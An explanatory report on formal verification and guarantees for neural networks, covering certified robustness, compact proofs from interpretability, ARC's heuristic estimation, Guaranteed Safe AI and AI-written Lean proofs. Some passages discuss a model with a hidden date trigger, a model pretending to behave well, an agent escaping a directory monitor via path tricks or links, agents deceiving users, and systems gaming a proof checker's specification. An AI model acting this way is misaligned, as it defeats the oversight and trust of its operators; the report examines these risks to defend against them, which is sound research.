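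Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so a program runs the network on a few noisy copies to guess the winning answer, then on many new ones to compute a lower limit on $p$. If 1,000 new copies all give that answer, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for $\sigma=0.5$. If 100,000 do, the radius is still only 1.91. The confidence level applies to the random noise drawn for each image, so if someone certifies 10,000 images this way, up to about ten certificates may be wrong.

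Smoothing provides a guarantee for the averaged classifier, not for the trained network itself, as ordinary verification does. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the averaged classifier, which means running the network many times for every prediction.

### Combining proofs with samples

A proof about one image does not cover new images. The simplest way to cover them is to apply the held-out test bound to certified accuracy. The first CIFAR-10 network in the table had a certified accuracy of 66.0% on 10,000 images, and the bound's margin for that many images is 1.2 points. With 95% confidence, the network therefore classifies at least 64.8% of new images correctly under every change of up to 2/255, provided that nobody used the test images to choose the network. This guarantee accounts for the worst change to each image, but it is still an average over images.

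Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, obtain such a guarantee from training data. They count a training example as an error unless the smoothed classifier classifies it correctly with a certified radius of at least $R$. This error rate is at least as high as the share of examples on which an attacker could succeed, so applying the small-kl PAC-Bayes theorem to it gives an upper limit on that share for new data. The certificate covers a classifier that draws its weights from the posterior and adds noise to every input.

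Smoothing makes the errors computable and also counteracts a drawback of random weights. Mustafa and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that random weights make attacks more damaging on average, because each draw has its own weak points. Smoothing limits how quickly the answer can change, whatever the weights are. The bounds were nonvacuous for networks with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST and 41 million on CIFAR-10, and they were only slightly higher than the certified error rates on test images. Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight large GPUs.

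As with ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds, much of the tightness came from training the prior on data. Without a trained prior, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing.

Walker and Lomuscio use proofs to narrow a held-out bound, but the gain is small. By their formula, with 100 test examples and 95% confidence, proving that the network makes no errors on a region with 21% of the probability reduces the margin from 12.2 to 11.1 percentage points. They suggest estimating a region's probability by counting how many fresh examples fall inside it.

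A proof that the network never fails in a much larger region could bound its failure rate. If fewer than one input in a million falls outside that region, the failure rate is below one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that so few inputs fall outside still takes three million fresh inputs, but a program can check that each lies in the region, so nobody has to judge the network's answers.

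Sampling becomes unnecessary if the region contains every possible input. One of the competition's problem sets comes close to this. Each problem is to determine whether a safety condition for a control system holds in every state within fixed limits. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the condition in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. The networks in this set have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

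## Shorter proofs from understanding how a network works

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN makes no assumption about what a network has learned, so it may have to split the inputs into an enormous number of cases. Someone who knows which algorithm the network runs could treat many inputs alike and finish the proof sooner. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out such algorithms from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether it leads to shorter proofs.

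### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

They trained 151 copies of a small transformer, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the copies answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program $C$, given the weights of any network $M$ of this type, returns a number no higher than the network's true score:

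$$C(M)\le\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[f(x,M(x))\big].$$

Here $D$ is uniform over all inputs, and $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the score is the accuracy. The second part is the record of running $C$ on a particular network. This record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. At one extreme, $C$ returns zero for every network, which gives a very short proof of a vacuous bound. At the other, $C$ tries all 16.8 million inputs and returns the exact accuracy.

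The proofs in between rely on what the researchers found inside the networks. Each network has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the average, and the head copies that number to the output. The last number also has a small direct effect on the output, and the order of the numbers has a small effect too.

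The *cubic proof* uses the fact that attention is an average. Take an input whose largest number is $m$, whose last number is $l$, and whose other two numbers are $a$ and $b$. Compare the right answer with any wrong one. Leaving order aside, the right answer's lead, multiplied by the total attention weight, is a sum $N(a,b)$ with one term for each number. With $m$ and $l$ fixed,

$$N(a,b)=\tfrac12\big[N(a,a)+N(b,b)\big].$$

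If the right answer scores highest on the two simpler inputs, where $a$ and $b$ are equal, it must also score highest on the original. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. There are on the order of $64^3$, or 262,000, combinations of these numbers, and the program assumes the least favorable order for each.

Still shorter proofs find the worst effect of each component separately and add up the results, instead of going through all combinations of three numbers. The resulting bound can be much too low. Suppose one component gives the right answer a lead of 10 when the largest number is small and 0 when it is large, and another does the reverse. The true lead is always 10, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues closed much of this gap by moving the average effect of the second component into the first before taking the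 minimums, which gives 10 in this example.

They tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows six of them, with the average accuracy each proved across the 151 networks. The last two replace some of the network's matrices with simple approximations and then allow for the resulting error.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
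| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Approximate matrices, careful error limits | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Approximate matrices, cruder error limits | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points. The proof in the last row guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

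Sampling is easier if you only want to know the accuracy. If a network answers 63 random inputs correctly, its accuracy is at least 95.3% with 95% confidence, and this requires no understanding of how the network works. The proof's bound holds with certainty, and the proof also tests the explanation of how the network works. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length that approximated the attention matrix by its single strongest pattern. They found that the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the approximation better.

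### How small errors make a bound vacuous

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by replacing the parts of the network it leaves out with zeros or averages and checking whether the network still works. A proof needs a stricter test because the unexplained parts might interact in any way, so the program has to give them the values that most reduce the network's performance.

These worst cases compound when several matrices are multiplied together, as they are to compute the attention scores. Gross and colleagues found that the error was small when they approximated the product by its strongest pattern. Approximating the individual matrices instead gave a bound on the combined error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

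Suppose each entry of a matrix product is a sum of 64 terms, each with an error of size $\varepsilon$. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $8\varepsilon$. In the worst case it is $64\varepsilon$, eight times as large. After three such multiplications, the worst case is about 512 times the typical one. Multiplying out the matrices would give the true error, but the approximation was meant to avoid that work.

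Compression bounds avoid this problem by measuring the effect of approximation on data, so rounding errors that cancel out do not affect them. Their penalty for description length adds up over the weights and shrinks with more training examples. In a compact proof, errors can multiply from one layer to the next, as in the norm-based bounds, and more examples do not reduce them.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't compound in a real network. Even in their one-layer networks, they could not find a much shorter way to check the part that copies the chosen number.

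### Group operations and modular addition

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both.

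In their explanation, the network represents the five objects by five evenly spaced unit vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$ that permutes these vectors. For rearrangements $x$ and $y$, a typical part of the network gives a proposed answer $z$ the score

$$-\sum_{b,b'}\big(b\cdot\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\big)\max\big(0,\,a\cdot(b-b')\big),$$

where $b$ and $b'$ run over the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed direction. If $z$ is right, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ leaves everything in place, and the first factor is just $b\cdot b'$. The terms with $b=b'$ vanish because the second factor is zero. In all the others $b\cdot b'=-1/4$, the lowest value possible, so the score is as high as it can be. A wrong answer turns some of these values into 1, which lowers the score.

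The score depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so the right answer has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs. A program can therefore check an idealized network that follows the formula exactly by running it once. The program then calculates a bound on how far the trained network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and counts a pair as correct only if the lead is larger than this bound.

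This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. For about half the networks, the proved accuracy was zero. Many of these networks deviated from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the pairs of vectors in the sum. Wu and colleagues found these gaps in their understanding when they failed to get a bound.

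A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for every network. Standard experiments that alter parts of a network had seemed to favor that explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network where it could not be true. They add that a vacuous bound like this is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may be more pessimistic than the explanation requires.

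Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked on transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier work had described what went into the network's 512 ReLU neurons and what came out, but had established the connection only by trying all inputs. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a proposed answer $c$ and a frequency $k$,

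$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\big(0,\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\big)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron evaluates the function inside the integral at its own angle $\phi$, which gives the height of a rectangle, and its weights determine the width. Adding up the neurons' outputs approximates the area under the curve.

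The error of such a sum is easy to bound because the curve has a maximum slope and each rectangle is narrow. At one frequency in Yip and colleagues' main network, neighboring angles were 0.054 apart on average. With even spacing, the error bound would be about a fifth of the integral's average size. The time needed to compute the bound grows with the number of weights rather than the number of input pairs. However, the bound covers only this layer's approximation of the integral, and they count any bound on relative error below 100% as nonvacuous. A nonvacuous bound therefore does not by itself guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

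### Proving that a circuit matches its network

While these studies used an explanation to shorten a proof, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proofs to check explanations. The explanations are *circuits*, small parts of a network that supposedly account for some behavior. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activations of all other parts and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs, so the circuit may still fail on slightly different inputs.

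Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed the same input to both, and treat the pair as one larger network. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input within a small distance of given examples. In a second kind of guarantee, the input stays fixed and the activations outside the circuit may take any values that nearby inputs could produce.

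The algorithm starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement. Repeating this until no single component can be removed may take a number of proofs proportional to the square of the number of components. The resulting circuit may still be larger than necessary. In one six-component example, three components form a circuit that fails if any one is removed, but removing two at once leaves a single component that works perfectly.

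The experiments used image classifiers that are common in verification research. The method produced circuits that provably agreed with the original network, while circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing with it after tiny changes to the input. But the guarantee holds only near the chosen examples, and every step depends on a verifier that can handle a network at least as large as the original. Agreement also does not imply correctness, since a faithful circuit reproduces the network's mistakes.

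### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, regards proofs about large networks as unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), a post by Jacob Hilton, argues that the notion of proof is too strict because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody can prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but almost everyone expects it because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than the others.

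ARC wants to reason about neural networks in the same way. A *heuristic argument* assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and uses the known connections to make a best estimate. New information can overturn the estimate but not a valid proof. ARC produced such an estimate for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The estimate roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of assuming the worst case, and came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

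The assumption is most useful for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

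If the three conditions always occur together, however, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. A heuristic argument that left out such a connection would be as overconfident as assuming that separately written flight programs fail independently.

### Surprise accounting

Anyone using heuristic arguments needs a way to tell whether an explanation leaves out something important. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which adds two quantities measured in bits: the number of coincidences the explanation relies on, and how surprising the network's behavior remains once we accept the explanation.

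ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. If we expected TRUE and FALSE to be equally likely for each one, this would be 256 bits of surprise.

The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this adds one bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and lowers the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits. The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern, and wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. The bottom half therefore always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE.

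| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second pattern hardly reduces the total surprise, but the third explanation could not remove all the surprise without it. Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it, so no shorter explanation should exist. In general, ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise matches the amount of optimization used to choose the network.

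The total resembles a description length, and it also depends on a choice made beforehand, such as treating AND and OR as equally likely. A description-length bound holds even if that choice is poor, but surprise accounting has no such theorem. A low total is a reason to trust an explanation, but it does not bound the error of the resulting estimate.

### Results on tiny and random networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard it is to explain a network completely. It collects networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, a network with ten parameters is enough. ARC worked out from the weights that this network should err about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. The explanation took about 40 bits, plausibly as much information as training had put into the network.

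The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers identified what five of its 16 neurons do and used this to build a better network by hand, but they could not use it to get a good estimate of the original network's accuracy.

ARC now aims to do at least as well as sampling, which is a more modest goal than full understanding. Averaging $N$ random runs of a network $M$ estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]/N$. ARC conjectures that, for every network, some explanation no longer than the weights (up to a constant factor) allows an estimate at least this accurate with about the same amount of computation. The estimate must be *mechanistic*, meaning that it follows from the network's structure.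 ARC has no formal definition of this, but gives an example in which the known structure suggests an average output of 0 and 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs and still assume 0 for the rest, because it has no explanation that connects them.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes the clearest success so far, which is for networks with random weights. The method approximates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs, without ever running the network. For instance, if the input to a ReLU unit is roughly Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the unit's average output is about $0.4\sigma$. Unlike interval propagation, which ignores correlations among units, the method tracks them, including some that involve three or more units.

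For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. Using about as much computation as $N$ samples, they sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. However, they often ran slower than sampling because ARC had not optimized the code for the hardware. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods on the same kind of network.

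This method tracks only the simplest departures from a Gaussian distribution. It ignores the more complicated ones that training creates, some of which may matter most in a trained network. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

### Should anyone rely on such estimates?

The case for such explanations is strongest where both sampling and proof fail. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that contain no sign of that year would not reveal the problem, and a proof about a large model is out of reach. An explanation of why the model behaves well in tests might show that its good behavior depends on the date.

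*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) points out that when mathematicians and physicists meet a surprising result in a computation, they nearly always find an explanation that predicts it, even when they can't prove it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) observes that the most promising theories of neural networks likewise favor accurate predictions of average behavior over rigorous worst-case bounds.

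A heuristic estimate, unlike a statistical bound, has no known probability of being wrong. ARC hopes to show that its estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training, but this would not guarantee accuracy for any particular network. The estimator also uses the explanation it receives without checking it. Researchers can compare estimates with sampling when failures are common enough to observe, but they want the estimates mainly for failures too rare to sample. Training a model to lower its estimated failure rate could also favor weights for which the estimate is too low.

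Another objection is that an explanation has to accept some facts about the world as given. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training data, and no analysis of the weights can derive that fact from anything simpler. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, asks which facts an explanation may assume. If it may assume that the model behaves well whenever asked, a model that is only pretending would pass. Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very skeptical that its plans could work.

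In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, Christiano replied that ARC now intends to explain everything about the computation itself and to assume only facts about the data, preferably simple ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. ARC has not yet tested this approach on real data, and Christiano considers doing so less urgent than explaining trained networks in purely computational settings.

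Even there, the plan depends on finding explanations automatically, using not much more compute than it takes to train the network. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not to work out. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

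## Writing the specification and automating the proof

ARC's estimates and the earlier proofs concern what a network computes, such as whether it finds the largest of four numbers. People who worry about advanced AI also want to know how a system will affect the world when it acts on its answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for proving what those effects will be.

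### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Ideally, the verifier produces a proof that no violation can occur. An upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts, as does an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation.

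A world model is necessary because many harms depend on where an output is used as well as on the output itself. Closing a valve may be routine in one chemical plant and cause an explosion in another, so analyzing the command alone can't show that it is safe. The model has to cover only the future effects that matter to the specification, but it must cover all of them, and it should err on the side of allowing too many possibilities. If it can't predict what people will do, it can list what they might do, and the verifier has to prove the property for each possibility.

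Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no model, because the safety property holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications, from human judges' intuitions to a complete account of everything people might want. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write specifications from the middle of this range, such as a requirement that a robot not collide with anything.

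Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=1/10{,}000$, this is 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. A proof cannot establish $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ describes how well the model fits the world. It takes about three million independent checks without an error to show that $\varepsilon$ is below one in a million, the same number as for any other failure that rare.

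The definition doesn't restrict how developers build the AI system, and the verifier may examine its outputs instead of its weights. A language model could write a control program for a power grid, and a *gatekeeper* could reject the program unless it came with a valid proof. Nobody would then have to prove anything about the language model. This works for outputs that have a precise meaning, such as programs, but not for ordinary conversation.

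### What ARIA has funded

Dalrymple led an attempt to build such systems at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's overview, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the program's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, revised the plan in May 2026. She explains in the program's new thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

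By then ARIA had canceled a competition to fund a team that would train AI models for this kind of work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that ordinary frontier models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved £18 million from model training to tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents.

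These projects are meant to find out whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. They don't attempt to prove that a general-purpose assistant is safe. Building a world model can take a lot of work even for an ordinary industry. In one of the earlier projects, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains in order to model them.

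### Proofs about symbols, harms in the world

Critics of these plans object that a proof can show that a formal description has some property, but not that the description fits the world. The fit is close for a program running on a computer, but nobody has a complete set of rules for living things or societies. Even with the rules, someone would still need to measure the starting conditions. Predicting whether an arbitrary DNA sequence could harm people might require simulating years of a virus's activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

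Existing uses of formal verification are much more modest. Engineers verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but did not prove that the rover would land safely. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash, although such a proof would be very valuable. Even a correct proof about a machine is useful only if the customer receives the machine the proof describes. Ammann lists this last difficulty among the program's open problems.

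Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is not convincing, because a model can be good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works without covering every plan that might work, which is what a verifier needs.

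A better reply is that engineers can design systems to be verified, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, even though nobody can prove that all other sequences are harmless. Even an untrusted AI system could do the designing, if it submitted a proof with its design and a small trusted program checked the proof. How well this approach works depends on the property to be proved, as two examples show.

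### An agent that writes only inside one directory

Suppose an AI agent edits files and must never write outside a directory called `project`. Proving this from the model's weights would mean covering every text the agent might read. Instead, a developer can place a small program, a *monitor*, between the model and the operating system. The model can access files only by sending requests to the monitor, which carries out a request only if the file is inside the directory.

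The theorem is then that no sequence of requests can cause a write outside `project`. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds for any model, including one that is trying to escape. The proof covers perhaps a few hundred lines of code, which the developer can keep simple to make the proof easier.

Stating the property still takes some care. The path `project/../payroll` starts in the right directory and leads out of it. A file inside the directory may be a link to one outside. Another process might swap a folder for such a link between the monitor's check and the write. If the agent may run programs, the property has to cover their writes too. A competent programmer can list these cases. If the formal description of the operating system includes links, an attempted proof will fail until the monitor handles them.

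The guarantee assumes that the operating system and hardware behave as described and that the agent has no other route to the files. It also doesn't prevent the agent from deleting everything in `project`, or from leaving a harmful program there for someone to copy and run elsewhere. Ruling out harm to other software would be a different kind of problem. To prove that the agent's normal-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, we would need a description of all those databases, including their bugs.

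### An agent that does not deceive its user

Now suppose the agent must not deceive its user. A specification that forbids false statements would have to define what is true. It would also treat honest mistakes as deception and allow true statements chosen to mislead.

Another option is to forbid statements that the agent believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar step for harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so one might require only that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. The theorem would need a formula for computing the agent's beliefs from the network's activations. If the formula is wrong, the agent can still lie despite a valid proof.

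Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications in which a trained network stands in for a concept that is hard to define. A detector could score each answer for deception, and the verifier could prove that the score always stays low. But as with any automatic judge, the guarantee would cover only the detector's scores.

Deception also depends on what the user concludes from an answer. Almost any sentence could mislead somebody, so if the specification accounts for every possible reaction, only a silent agent would pass. If it accounts for fewer reactions, an agent that speaks can pass, but the specification then relies on assumptions about how people interpret language, and no proof can justify those assumptions.

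Designing for verification helps with parts of the problem. When the agent reports on its work, the program that ran the tests can fill in how many passed, and the monitor can list the files that changed. A theorem can guarantee that these entries match the records. The agent could still mislead the user in the rest of the report.

A formal guarantee has four separate costs, and the two properties differ greatly in most of them:

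| Cost | Writes only inside a directory | Does not deceive the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the property | Listing the ways to reach a file | Defining belief and misleading answers, which nobody knows how to do |
| Finding the proof | Reasoning about a small program | Reasoning about the model's weights |
| Checking the proof | Automatic and fast | Automatic, but possibly too long to run |
| Validating the assumptions | Testing the operating system and hardware, and looking for other routes to the files | Also testing theories of how the network represents beliefs and how users interpret answers |

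### What it cost to verify one kernel

The directory monitor relies on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory and what each program may do. A kernel can be verified, as one called seL4 has been. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel* (2009) that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only about six person-years.

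The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. Writing the top-level specification took about four person-months, and finding the proof took some 60 times as much labor. The proof shows that the C code does what the specification describes, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct.

Ammann recounts that verified components, including seL4, later withstood sustained attacks by security testers in a US military research program, which tried them on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. But Ammann adds that such proofs have required disproportionately more effort as systems grow, and most software is far larger than seL4's 8,700 lines.

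### What AI provers have made cheaper

Finding the proof took more effort than any other part of seL4, and finding proofs now takes far less of it, at least in mathematics. The evidence comes from *formalization*, which means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check every step. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language for proofs.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had expected the project to take years, but dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the agents succeeded only with a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs.

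*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that used neither the platform nor a researcher's guidance. A team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours and produced a third as many output tokens as the first run. But the agents had a head start, because they received the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, the definitions these used, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project.

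Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the largest of these projects, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Nine days later, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reported the formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

| Formalization | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
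| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 43 million |
| Stacks Project | not stated | not stated | 16 million |

Lean checks the steps in the 13 million lines, so a person needs to check only the statement of the theorem and the definitions and axioms behind it. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that it matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups requires more reading because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. No library has an agreed version of "the agent does not deceive its user" to compare with.

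Formalization can also expose gaps in an argument. Axiom's agents and staff had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof, besides many smaller errors such as missing hypotheses. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument at this step and use a different route. Formalizing a safety argument could likewise reveal a missing hypothesis, such as the assumption that a directory contains no links. A prover can show that the argument needs this assumption, but someone still has to check whether it is true of the computer in use.

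### Why networks remain hard to prove things about

Both Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification had human proofs for the agents to follow. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says the result shows what formalization can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics. Nobody has an informal proof that a large language model is honest, so agents have nothing to formalize. They might still find a proof themselves, because AI also produces new mathematics, for example in recent work on the Riemann hypothesis.

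Proof length is the more serious obstacle. A better prover finds a short proof sooner if there is one, but it can't make the shortest proof shorter. For neural networks, a single bad input is enough to show that a property fails, and a computer can check it quickly. Showing that no bad input exists may take far more work. Verification is NP-complete, so if NP differs from co-NP, as complexity theorists widely believe, some networks have true properties with no proof of manageable length, whatever the method.

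That is a worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier. But mathematical proofs are short because mathematicians have found structure that lets one argument cover infinitely many cases, and researchers have found such structure in only a few tiny networks. Even there, the shortest proofs guaranteed much less than the longer ones. The number of weights is also a difficulty. Written one per line, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill about 1,600 times as many lines as Axiom's classification. A computer can store them more compactly, but the proof still has to account for their effects.

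Better provers could still help in limited ways with proofs about networks. The general argument behind a compact proof is ordinary mathematics, so an AI system could try many variants of it.

Ammann's program also includes plans to use AI to search for *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a neural network controls a drone's height and at least halves the error $e$ every second. Then the function $V(e)=e^2$ falls to a quarter of its value or less each second, so the error shrinks toward zero. A verifier only has to check that $V$ falls in one step from every starting point, rather than follow every possible flight. For more complicated systems, researchers train a second network to serve as $V$. The verifier must then check the one-step condition for both networks together with a model of the system, so the method is subject to the size limits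 of existing verifiers.

### Where cheap proofs could help most

The clearest opportunity for automated proof is the ordinary software around a model, such as monitors, kernels and firewalls. Proofs of such software are long because the code has many cases, and they usually need repairs whenever the code changes. AI agents can both write and repair them. A theorem about a finished design is also less likely to need new mathematics than one about trained weights. ARIA's eight projects are testing whether the speed of the mathematical projects carries over to production software.

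As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter more. Suppose an AI system must write a program that sorts a list and prove that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. ARIA points out that it is harder to get a faulty program past a proof checker than past a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a system trained to pass the checker could still learn to exploit anything the specification leaves out. Ammann accepts that trust will increasingly rest on specifications and assumptions, and ARIA's program is funding tools that help people examine both, for example by showing unexpected cases that a specification allows.

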